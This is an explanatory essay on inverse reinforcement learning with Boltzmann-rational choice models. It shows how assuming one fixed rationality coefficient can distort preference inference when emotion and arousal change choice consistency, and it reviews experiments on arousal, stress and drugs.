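# Inverse reinforcement learning with emotion-dependent rationality and time-varying noise

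## Inferring preferences from noisy choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for working out what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total, whereas IRL infers the reward function from the behaviour. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under that name in 1998, although control theorists had studied much the same problem as "inverse optimal control" since the 1960s (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Engineers have since applied IRL to navigation in Google Maps, to robots, and to self-driving cars in heavy traffic.

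Some of these applications need only good imitation. If a car learns to merge the way human drivers do, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward matches what the drivers wanted. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this use from attempts to understand someone's actual preferences and intentions, where the inferred reward has to be right. Emotion causes problems mainly for the second use. An angry person may do things they disown an hour later, and a method that assumes every action reflects what the person wants will infer preferences they do not have.

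Nearly all IRL methods allow for some mistakes, usually by assuming a constant amount of randomness in a person's choices. A smaller group of models lets emotion, the situation or the passage of time change how consistently the person chooses, how far ahead they look, or what they notice. Both kinds use the same basic method.

### States, actions and long-run value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.75, a reward of 4 is worth 3 if it arrives in one step and 2.25 if it arrives in two. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the model leaves out a person's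 mood unless the state includes it.

The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. One equation, the Bellman equation, ties it to the reward:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

Suppose someone has just read an insulting message from a colleague and can either fire off an angry reply or wait. The reply brings satisfaction worth 2 at once, and a soured working relationship worth −4 one step later. Waiting brings 0 throughout. With γ = 0.75, Q(reply) = 2 − 0.75 × 4 = −1, while Q(wait) = 0, so waiting is better by 1. (The numbers are invented, but they will do for the rest of the section.)

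A perfectly rational person with this reward function would never send the reply. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would therefore conclude with certainty from one angry reply that the person did not prefer waiting. One reply is far too little evidence for certainty, so IRL needs a model of error.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The standard model makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

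P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. With two options whose values differ by Δ, the formula shrinks to

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

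For the message, Δ = 1, so the person waits about 62% of the time if β = 0.5, 73% if β = 1 and 95% if β = 3. At β = 1, raising the difference from 1 to 5 raises the probability of the better choice from 73% to over 99%, so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes a cruder alternative, in which the probability of error is the same for every question. The formula contains β and Δ only as a product, so choices alone can't distinguish a weak preference held consistently from a strong one held erratically. This is one of several limits on what choices alone can reveal.

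Statisticians and psychologists call the coefficient β precision, choice consistency or inverse temperature. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a temperature equal to 1/β, so a higher value means more randomness. Skalse and Abate, confusingly, call β itself the temperature.

Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use entropy to justify modeling a person's choices with the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose an observer knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount ε. Many probability distributions fit that description, but the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumption. Its β rises as ε shrinks and is negative if the person does worse than chance. *Beyond Preferences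 in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this argument alongside another, which treats the person as someone who must spend energy to find out which option is best and who stops before being sure.

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) report that the model has also been used to explain how people bet, what they look at in adverts, and how the brain makes decisions. They mention an old criticism of how it handles irrelevant alternatives, citing Debreu (1960). For example, if two options are equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half, but if one of them is listed twice, its combined probability rises to two thirds, even though the person has no new option to choose from.

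Random-utility models, common in marketing research, are an alternative to the Boltzmann model. They assume that a person adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and picks the highest total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann model. Skalse and Abate also treat maximum causal entropy as a standard model. In that model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random, which favours plans that still work after a mistake. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would ruin the faster route. None of these models has a term for how the person feels.

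### From choices back to rewards

The Boltzmann formula runs from reward to behaviour. To go the other way, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

The middle term, the likelihood, is a product of Boltzmann probabilities, one for each observed choice. The last term, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before any choices were observed. The resulting posterior gives a probability for every candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a whole distribution because a typical set of observations fits several quite different rewards, which a single best guess would not show.

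Suppose there are two hypotheses about the person with the insulting message. Under the first, the person prefers peace, and waiting is better by 1, as above. Under the second, the person enjoys a fight, and replying is better by 1. Each hypothesis has a prior of one half, and β = 1. A single angry reply has probability 27% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second, so after one reply the posterior probability that the person enjoys a fight is 73%. Each further reply multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by exp(β), about 2.7, and each wait divides them by the same factor. After three replies and one wait, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

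With β = 3, each choice moves the odds by a factor of 20, and the same four choices give odds of about 400 to 1. With β = 0, the choices carry no information and the posterior stays at one half. When an observer infers preferences from choices, β therefore sets how much each action counts as evidence. An observer who sets β too high will infer too much from a few outbursts.

Real problems have far more than two candidate rewards, and nobody can compute the posterior exactly except in special cases. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step normally requires working out the best behaviour for a new reward, which is slow. Bajgar and colleagues search over Q values instead, since the Bellman equation turns those into rewards in a single step. Ratia and colleagues look for the one reward function that makes the observed choices most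 probable, rather than estimating the whole posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) make two assumptions that matter for everything that follows. They assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, and that the person's policy (the rule that links states to actions) is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what happened at earlier steps. Stationarity lets them multiply the probabilities of separate choices together. They also remark in a footnote that the probabilities should strictly depend on the person's level of reliability as another unknown quantity, but that treating it as a plain parameter is simpler. Most later work also treats it as a plain parameter.

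### Planners and rewards

The Boltzmann model is one of many accounts of how wants turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe them all in one notation. A planner p maps a reward function R, which represents everything the person wants, to a policy p(R), which is what the person does. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, bias and error. The pair (p, R) is a complete description of the person for the purposes of IRL, and it is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) matches that behaviour.

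A perfectly rational planner always picks the action with the highest Q, while the Boltzmann planner picks it most often. A greedy planner looks only at the immediate reward, so in the example it always sends the angry reply, since a reward of 2 is higher than 0. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) builds a collection of such planners by altering one piece of the Bellman equation at a time. Changing the discount rate models a short-sighted person, and changing beliefs about what follows from an action models an optimist or someone with an illusion of control.

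Standard IRL fixes p in advance and solves for R. If p is wrong, the inferred R will be wrong too. Solving for both at once is much harder, because many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour.

### Arousal, valence and hot states

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, which runs from sleepy to highly activated. Rage, for example, is unpleasant and high in arousal. In *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making*, Asutay and Västfjäll (2022) had people rate both on two sliders after every gamble in a series, so a choice model can include the ratings trial by trial. However, according to *Conscious experience and emotion*, some psychologists doubt that arousal is a basic dimension of feeling.

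The distinction between hot and calm states comes from the economist George Loewenstein. In *Out of Control* (1996), he groups emotions and moods with hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain and drug craving as "visceral factors", and places decisions on a scale by how intense these factors are. Hot states are near the intense end. In a calm state, which Loewenstein usually calls "cold", emotions are weak and the body's needs are met. Hot states and high arousal overlap but differ, so a study that measures one does not necessarily measure the other. For example, a driver fighting off sleep is under a strong visceral influence but has very low arousal.

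Loewenstein argues against simply counting visceral factors as tastes, because they change faster than tastes, depend predictably on outside circumstances, and don't permanently change how a person is disposed to act. This distinction is useful in IRL because a reward function is normally meant to capture lasting preferences.

If the person in the example sends the reply and regrets it an hour later, they may have wanted to hurt the colleague, or they may have wanted peace all along and anger led to a choice that worked against that. Settling on the wrong explanation is a misattribution error. An observer may mistake an effect of anger for a preference, or may dismiss a real grievance as temper because the person was shouting when they expressed it.

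Regret seems to be a useful clue to which choices were irrational, but relying on it requires a further assumption, often a sensible one, that the person's calm judgement is right. Armstrong observes in *Normative assumptions* that when people regret their own act and not just how it turned out ("Why didn't I stop to think?"), they come to see themselves as partly irrational. But they feel this regret when they are calm, and calm people are poor judges of themselves in hot states. Loewenstein told Social Science Space in 2022 that people keep mispredicting their behaviour in hot states however often they have been through them.

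### Where emotion can enter the model

Emotion can change four things in the model: the coefficient β, the discount rate or planning depth (how many steps ahead the person considers), attention, and the reward itself. Designers of artificial agents have already tried several of these. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a 2017 survey, lists one system in which anger sets the temperature and relief sets the discount, and another in which emotion adjusts planning depth. Those are engineering choices and aren't evidence about people. Loewenstein's essay is about people and covers everything except β. He writes that anger increases the taste for aggression, and that intense visceral states narrow attention and make people focus more on the present.

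The table applies each change to the angry message, starting from a calm person with β = 3.

| What emotion changes | Change in the example | Q(reply) − Q(wait) | Chance of the angry reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (calm state) | β = 3, γ = 0.75 | −1 | 5% |
| β | β falls to 0.5 | −1 | 38% |
| Discount | γ falls to 0.25 | +1 | 95% |
| Attention | only a third of the later damage registers | +1 | 95% |
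| Reward | satisfaction rises from 2 to 4 | +1 | 95% |

A fall in β moves the probability of the reply toward one half but can never raise it above that. The other three changes can make the reply the more likely choice. Here they produce identical behaviour, but only a change in the reward alters what the person wants.

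## What one fixed noise level gets wrong

Researchers have usually chosen their constant β by convention. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) reports that earlier work either left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of data. Developers still typically keep β constant when they train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026).

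If someone is calm on some occasions and furious on others, no single noise level fits all of their choices. The size of the resulting error depends mostly on whether the person faces the same choices in both states.

### The same choice in two states

In the insulting-message example, waiting is better by 1, and the person waits 95% of the time when calm (β = 3) and 62% when angry (β = 0.5). If half the messages arrive in each state, an observer who can't tell the states apart sees the person wait 79% of the time.

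The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and in the Boltzmann model they equal β × Δ. The mixed data give log-odds of 1.31, which the observer divides by their assumed β to estimate the preference. Assuming the calm value of 3 gives 0.44, and assuming the average of the two values, 1.75, gives 0.75. Both estimates are too small, while assuming β = 1 gives 1.31, which is too large. All three have the right sign because the person waits more than half the time in either state, and therefore in any mixture of the two. The sign is guaranteed to be right only if emotion does nothing but add noise. An emotion that pushes choices in one direction can reverse the inferred preference even in a single comparison.

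The shrinkage is worse for strong preferences. If waiting were better by 2, the person would wait 86% of the time and the log-odds would be 1.85, so a preference twice as strong would look only 1.4 times as strong. The mixture behaves like a β of 1.75 for very weak preferences and approaches the angry value of 0.5 for very strong ones, since the person makes nearly all the remaining mistakes while angry, so no constant β reproduces the whole pattern. But if every comparison has the same mix of calm and angry choices, a stronger preference always produces more consistent choices, and the observer gets the order right.

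*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a simpler case where the noise is the same for every choice. Doubling the temperature (1/β) is equivalent to halving every difference in value, so someone who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time would now do so 75% of the time. In a small simulated grid world, the paper's method for correcting a flawed reward function worked equally well when the temperature rose by 10%, but worse when it doubled.

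### Different choices in different states

The observer can infer the wrong order of preference when the person makes some comparisons while calm and others while angry. Suppose the colleague keeps sending insults, and the person can send a polite email (A), talk it through face to face (B) or say nothing (C). The true rewards are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0, so the person most prefers to talk. The person chooses between emailing and silence on quiet mornings, when they are calm and β = 2, and between talking and silence straight after meetings, when they are angry and β = 0.5. The observer never sees a choice between emailing and talking.

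| Comparison | State | True difference | How often the person picks A or B over C | Log-odds | Difference inferred with β = 1 | Difference inferred with the true β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | calm, β = 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B against C | angry, β = 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An observer who assumes β = 1 concludes that A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and so that the person would rather email than talk. The truth is the other way round. Nothing in the person's behaviour points that way: they pick the better option most of the time in both states. The observer has mistaken the unsteadiness of the angry choices for a weaker preference. With the two βs known, dividing each log-odds by its own β recovers the true rewards exactly. (Learning the βs from the same choices is a separate problem, and a harder one.)

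The arrangement is artificial, but in real life people also face some choices mostly in particular moods. For example, they usually decide whether to walk out of an argument during the argument, when they are often angry.

Skalse and Abate proved results that generalize the example. They consider an observer who knows the exact probability of every action in every state and uses the Boltzmann model. If the observer's only error is a wrong constant β, the inferred reward is the true one multiplied by a positive number, up to changes that don't affect how policies compare, so the observer still ranks every policy correctly. With any other kind of error, such as assuming a constant β when it varies from state to state, the ranking can be wrong.

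They also proved that the observer still identifies the best action in each state if that action remains the most probable one and every action has some chance of being chosen. In the example, the observer correctly concludes that emailing beats silence and that talking beats silence. The observer misjudges only how emailing compares with talking, a choice they never saw. That error doesn't matter to an observer who only needs to know the best action in familiar situations. But people usually infer a reward function to apply it to new choices, and a new choice might well be between emailing and talking.

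### A β that is constant but wrong

In theory, a wrong constant β looks harmless compared with other errors in the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that no error in β, however large, changes the inferred ranking of policies, whereas an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or in the assumed effects of actions can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases, and researchers disagree somewhat about how much they matter. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, maliciously chosen errors in the model of the person can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but they gave conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error. Skalse and Abate reply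 that one of those conditions is opaque and that nobody has shown it holds in ordinary cases.

All of this assumes unlimited data. With only a handful of choices, a wrong β does real harm.

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues measured how much assuming the wrong β harms reward inference. Their simulated person moved around a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, and the reward function gave each colour a value. The person could demonstrate a route, say which of two routes was better, or stop a robot partway along its route. The researchers compared an observer that assumed β = 1, one that knew the true β, and one that estimated β beforehand by watching the person pursue reward functions the observer already knew. Each then inferred an unknown reward function from five pieces of feedback. The observer with the estimated β did about as well as the one with the true β. The observer that assumed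 β = 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than β = 1 implies, but only slightly worse when the person was more consistent.

Assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a β because it makes a single slip stronger evidence against the true reward. Suppose waiting really is better by 1 and the person sends the angry reply anyway. Under the true reward, the probability of that reply is 27% if the observer assumes β = 1, but under 1% if the observer assumes β = 5. An observer who assumes too low a β stays unsure for longer. Ghosal and colleagues found that too low a β also made the sizes of the inferred rewards less accurate, even where the resulting behaviour was just as good. This matters to anyone who wants to know how much a person cares about something, and not only what to do for them.

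These results are easier to reconcile with the theory because Ghosal and colleagues considered only reward functions of a fixed overall size. Their observers therefore could not make up for a wrong β by scaling the whole reward up or down, as the theorem allows.

They also tested simulated people whose mistakes were not random. An estimated β helped with short-sighted people and with people who attend mostly to the most intense moments. For a person with both biases, the share of achievable reward lost was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with an estimated β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Estimating β did not help with optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. With strong optimism, no reward function combined with Boltzmann noise came close to matching the behaviour. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well with every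 candidate reward, so the observer couldn't tell which was right. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the observer has found the right preferences.

A user study then tested seven people on the same kind of grid. They knew which reward to pursue and gave demonstrations under time pressure, steering a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Estimating β improved inference from these demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants could make at leisure and mostly got right. The gain was clearest when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because β also affects which question looks most informative. The sample was very small, and the noise came from an awkward interface and time pressure, not from emotion. Even so, the same people were noisy at one task and nearly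 perfect at another within a single session, which is hard to reconcile with one β per person.

Estimating β this way would be awkward when rationality depends on emotion. It requires a session in which the person pursues a known goal, and people will usually be calm during it. The resulting β would be too high for the choices they make when angry, and overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it.

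Bajgar and colleagues ran a test in 2026 with their Q-value method. They picked four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in a simulated grid world, then paired each simulated person with each of the four assumed values. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action compared with the person it had learned from. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. With more data this advantage faded, but a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate, so the practical advice is still to guess low when in doubt, as it was in 2022.

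The default β is sometimes high. *Human irrationality* includes simulations in which the observer always assumed a Boltzmann planner with β = 10, whatever bias the person had. The observer's inferences were far worse under this assumption than when it knew the person's bias. In one grid world, a person who could look at most four steps ahead headed for a nearby reward because they didn't see a better one further away. The observer inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one.

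### Why a cautious β does not restore the order

A low β keeps an observer from reading too much into each choice, but it doesn't stop the observer in the email example from reading too much into the calm choices relative to the angry ones. With any constant β, the observer infers a value of 2/β for A and 1/β for B, so A comes out twice as valuable as B whether β is 0.1 or 10.

Estimating the constant from data does not help either. Suppose the observer watches equal numbers of both comparisons while already knowing the true rewards, as in the calibration sessions of Ghosal and colleagues. The best-fitting constant is about 0.79. With that constant, the same pattern of choices gives A = 2.5 and B = 1.3, which is still the wrong order.

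Assuming a lower β slows the observer's mistake, but more data still makes the observer more confident in the wrong rewards. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the true rewards (A = 1, B = 2) and the reversed ones (A = 2, B = 1). At an assumed β of 1, each pair of observations, one calm and one angry, multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed rewards by about 1.16 on average. The odds typically reach 20 to 1 after twenty pairs and about 1,800 to 1 after fifty. At an assumed β of 0.25, reaching 20 to 1 takes eighty pairs.

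Keeping a full posterior distribution over rewards has the same limit. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends this to guard against accidental patterns in the data, but adds that it does not help with systematically biased feedback. In the email example, the feedback is unbiased, but the distribution still concentrates on the wrong order because the observer's model introduces a systematic error.

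Directly comparing A and B would help more than caution. Suppose the observer also sees the person choose between emailing (A) and talking (B) while angry, as often as each of the other two choices, and the person picks talking 62% of the time. With a constant β of 1, the best-fitting rewards now put B above A, but only by about 0.15, when the true difference is 1. The new choices also show that β can't be constant. If it were, the log-odds of A over C would equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. But the log-odds of A over C are 2, while the other two add up to only 0.5. The observer could detect this mismatch without knowing the person's mood.

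## What arousal does to choices in experiments

Experiments don't consistently show that arousal makes choices noisier, as anger does in the insulting-message example, where it lowers β from 3 to 0.5. The study that tested this most directly found the opposite. Most of the evidence is about arousal in general rather than anger. Researchers measure arousal through ratings, pupil size or heart rate, or try to change it with stress and drugs.

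### Rating arousal after every gamble

Asutay and Västfjäll tested 101 people online. Each person accepted or rejected 50 gambles, one at a time. Each gamble had four possible outcomes with stated probabilities, and the largest possible gain or loss was 75 Swedish kronor (about $7.50). The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision for real. They used people's valence and arousal ratings after each result to predict the next choice.

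The choice model has three parameters. A gain of x kronor has a subjective value of x^ρ, and a loss of x has a value of −λx^ρ. If the loss-aversion parameter λ is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains. If the curvature ρ is below 1, each extra krona adds less value than the one before, which makes people averse to risking gains. The gamble's value V is the sum of the four outcome values, each multiplied by its probability. Rejecting the gamble is worth 0, so

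P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cV))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Asutay and Västfjäll call c "choice consistency", and it is the β of this model.

They then let each parameter move with the person's feelings. For the loss aversion of person i on trial t, the equation is

λ(i, t) = λ(i) + b_V(i) × valence(i, t) + b_A(i) × arousal(i, t)

λ(i) is the person's average loss aversion. The coefficients b_V and b_A measure how much loss aversion changes when valence or arousal is one standard deviation above that person's average. The equations for ρ and c have the same form.

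| Parameter | At average arousal (95% interval) | Change per standard deviation of arousal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion λ | 0.96 to 1.09 | +0.01 to +0.07 |
| Curvature ρ | 0.50 to 0.61 | −0.13 to −0.04 |
| Consistency c | 1.49 to 2.13 | +0.06 to +0.68 |

When people felt more aroused, they were slightly more averse to losses and to risk, and they chose more consistently. These effects remained when the researchers controlled for the result of the previous gamble. Valence had no reliable effect on any of the three parameters.

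Adding arousal improved the model's predictions only a little. Asutay and Västfjäll compared models by WAIC (the widely applicable information criterion), which estimates how well a model would predict the choices of new participants. It combines fit to the observed choices with a penalty for flexibility, and lower scores are better. The model without feelings scored 2714, the model with valence and arousal 2698, and the model with arousal alone 2694. On the usual scale for WAIC, a drop of 20 over 5,050 choices means that the typical probability the model assigns to the choice a person actually made rises from 76.4% to 76.6%.

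The study also covers only mild arousal. A higher rating may often mean only that a sleepy participant had become more alert. Arousal rose after gains, losses and especially surprises in the gambles themselves, not after outside provocation such as an insult. Because the researchers measured arousal without manipulating it, something else, such as interest in the task, could have raised both the ratings and the consistency.

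Ratings can be poor predictors if they barely reflect what happens to people. In the lottery task of *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026), mood ratings correlated at only 0.08 with the average reward over the last three rounds, compared with 0.21 in a quiz. This is a less likely explanation for the missing valence effect in Asutay and Västfjäll's data, because gains clearly raised valence there and losses lowered it.

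### Consistency or curvature?

The rise in c is hard to interpret because ρ fell at the same time. One standard deviation of arousal goes with a fall in ρ from roughly 0.55 to 0.46, which lowers the value of a 50-krona gain from about 8.6 to 6.0. For the person to respond to that gain as strongly as before, c would have to rise by about 40%. Some of the measured rise in c may therefore only be offsetting the fall in ρ. Researchers can separate the two by using amounts of different sizes, because smaller amounts need a smaller offset. The value of a 5-krona gain falls only from 2.4 to 2.1, which a rise in c of about 16% would offset.

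The estimated rise in c was about 20%, too little to make up for the lower ρ when the amounts are large. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning 20 kronor or losing 10, and λ = 1. At average arousal, with ρ = 0.55 and c = 1.8, the person accepts it 81% of the time. At one standard deviation above average, with ρ = 0.46 and c = 2.2, they accept it 77% of the time. If the gamble is to win 10 or lose 20, acceptance rises from 19% to 23%. The aroused person takes the good gamble less often and the bad one more often, even though c has gone up. An observer who assumed that people value money in proportion to its amount would conclude that arousal had lowered β by about a fifth, so the sign of the estimated effect depends on the value function the observer assumes.

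Asutay and Västfjäll checked their method by simulating 100 groups of 101 people with known parameters and fitting the model to the simulated choices. The fits recovered λ and ρ separately, and recovered the group's c reliably when it was below 2. When c was above 2 and ρ above 1, the fits overestimated c in 30% of the simulations. The real participants had a ρ well below 1, so this overestimation probably doesn't explain the result. But the simulations tested only the three basic parameters, not the coefficients that tie them to arousal. Also, 50 choices per person is fewer than most such studies use.

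Consistency and risk attitude may also share a cause. In the brain-imaging study *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* (2026), moment-to-moment noise in the brain's representation of amounts was related both to how consistently people chose and to how much risk they took. A single change in this noise could appear as two separate changes in a model that has separate parameters for consistency and risk attitude.

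Consistency can be measured without assuming any value function, by counting how often a person's choices contradict one another. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* used this method, which would also work for arousal, and found that hunger made no difference to consistency.

### Stress

Experimenters can also raise arousal themselves, which deals with the problem of hidden causes. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016), 120 people held an arm in near-freezing water for three minutes, or in lukewarm water as a control, before making 150 choices between gambles and sure amounts. Everyone came on two days, with equal numbers assigned to each of the four possible orders of stress and control. The choice model was nearly the same as Asutay and Västfjäll's.

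The cold water raised the stress hormone cortisol but did not change risk attitude, loss aversion or consistency. Estimated consistency was 25.9 without stress and 25.8 with it (on a different scale from c above), and the 95% interval for the change ran from about −15% to +17%. In the gambling study, a one-standard-deviation increase in arousal went with a 20% rise in consistency, which falls just outside that interval. But the 20% estimate was very uncertain, so the two results may not conflict. Participants also began choosing at least ten minutes after the cold water, when their initial reaction may have passed even though cortisol was still high.

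Practice had a far larger effect than stress. Consistency rose by about a third from the first day to the second, and loss aversion also increased. If everyone had faced the cold water on the second day, stress would have appeared to make people more consistent.

Other results on stress are mixed. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* (2021) reports another null result. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025), people chose risky options less often right after stress, contrary to an earlier meta-analysis. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to researchers only counting how often people gamble. Someone who accepts a gamble 40% of the time will accept it only 31% of the time if their β doubles, even if their attitude to risk stays the same.

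### Drugs that act on arousal

Mathar, Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues (2022), in *The catecholamine precursor Tyrosine reduces autonomic arousal and decreases decision thresholds*, gave 28 healthy men a dose of tyrosine on one day and a placebo on another. Tyrosine is an amino acid that the body turns into dopamine and noradrenaline. An hour later, heart rate had fallen 7.7% after tyrosine and 5.0% after the placebo. Pupil size also fluctuated more after tyrosine, which the researchers took as a sign of lower arousal. Average pupil size, blink rate and heart-rate variability showed no clear effect. The researchers did not correct these exploratory tests for multiple comparisons.

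The men then did a learning task and a task with choices between smaller immediate and larger delayed rewards. They responded faster after tyrosine in both. The researchers explained this with a drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. Suppose the evidence builds up at a rate of kΔ, where Δ is the difference in value, and the thresholds are a distance a apart. If the person starts midway between them and the noise has a standard size, then

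P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−akΔ))

So β is equal to a × k, and someone who settles for less evidence has a lower β. (In the version that fitted best, the rate levels off for large differences, so the equality is only approximate.)

Tyrosine lowered the thresholds in both tasks. Mathar and colleagues conclude that this made choices noisier, and suggest that better planning kept the men's earnings in the learning task from falling. On this reading, lower arousal went with a lower β, which agrees with Asutay and Västfjäll. But tyrosine could also have changed the thresholds directly, through dopamine or noradrenaline, and slowed the heartbeat as a side effect.

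A larger study from the same laboratory casts doubt on the link to arousal. Brands, Knauth and colleagues (2026), in *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, gave the same dose of tyrosine to 63 men and women, who had to track which of several options currently paid best. The researchers had predicted that tyrosine would lower arousal and speed up responses, but arousal did not measurably change and responses were slightly slower. People chose the best option about 1.6 percentage points more often after tyrosine, and the model accounts for this with a higher β.

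Brands and colleagues also estimated how well each parameter in one session predicted the same parameter in the other. The correlation was about 0.6 for people's tendencies to explore uncertain options and to repeat choices, but −0.02 for β. Tyrosine and measurement error both affect these figures, so they don't prove that β changes with a person's condition, but they still count against measuring someone's β once and reusing it.

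Drugs that act more specifically on noradrenaline, which is closely involved in arousal, have both raised and lowered β. O'Callaghan, Hezemans and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning*, gave atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, to 19 people with Parkinson's disease. Their pupils widened, and β rose from about 2.7 to 8.7 when they were learning to win money. β also seemed to rise when they were learning to avoid losses, but the evidence for this was weaker. Parkinson's disease damages the brain's noradrenaline system, so these patients may have had too little noradrenaline before taking the drug.

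Propranolol blocks some of noradrenaline's effects. It made choices noisier in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, but in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* it made people less likely to ignore the options' values and choose at random.

### Pupil size before a choice

Pupils widen with arousal, so researchers can track arousal from moment to moment without asking people how they feel. Much of the evidence that arousal adds noise comes from pupil studies. Murphy, Vandekerckhove and Nieuwenhuis (2014), in *Pupil-Linked Arousal Determines Variability in Perceptual Decision Making*, had people judge the direction of moving patterns and found that they accumulated evidence at a more variable rate when their pupils were larger. *Sensory adaptation and pupil-linked arousal support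 flexible evidence accumulation* (2026) also links larger pupils to less efficient use of evidence. In *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* (2025), pupils grew before a period of random exploration and peaked as it began.

The link is weaker in *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* (Barkay, Gabay and Hertz, 2026), which recorded the pupils of 35 people as they chose between two slot machines over 320 short games. Pupils were slightly larger when people picked the machine with the lower average payout, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). When people picked the better machine, their pupils were larger if the two machines were close in value. People also make more mistakes on close choices, so large pupils and mistakes can occur together simply because a choice is hard.

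Arousal can also push choices in a particular direction. *Increased Baseline Pupil Size Linked to Uncertainty Avoidance in Decision Making* (Kakaei, Schlecht and Hauser, 2026) reports two experiments, with 45 people in total, that measured pupil size in the second before the options appeared. Pupils were larger before people chose the option they had more information about, but pupil size did not differ by whether they chose the higher-value option. A model with no term for uncertainty avoidance may treat this shift as noise.

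Studies that induce particular emotions find larger shifts. *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment with 176 people in which 78% of responses were risk-averse after induced guilt and 70% were risk-seeking after induced anger. A change in β alone could hardly explain this reversal, since noise can't move choices past an even split.

### Can the sign be fixed in advance?

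A popular way to reconcile the conflicting results is an inverted U, in which people perform best at medium arousal and worse when they are drowsy or overexcited. The idea goes back to Yerkes and Dodson in 1908, who also observed that the best level depends on the task. *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing* describes performance as peaking at medium arousal on hard tasks and at a higher level on easy ones.

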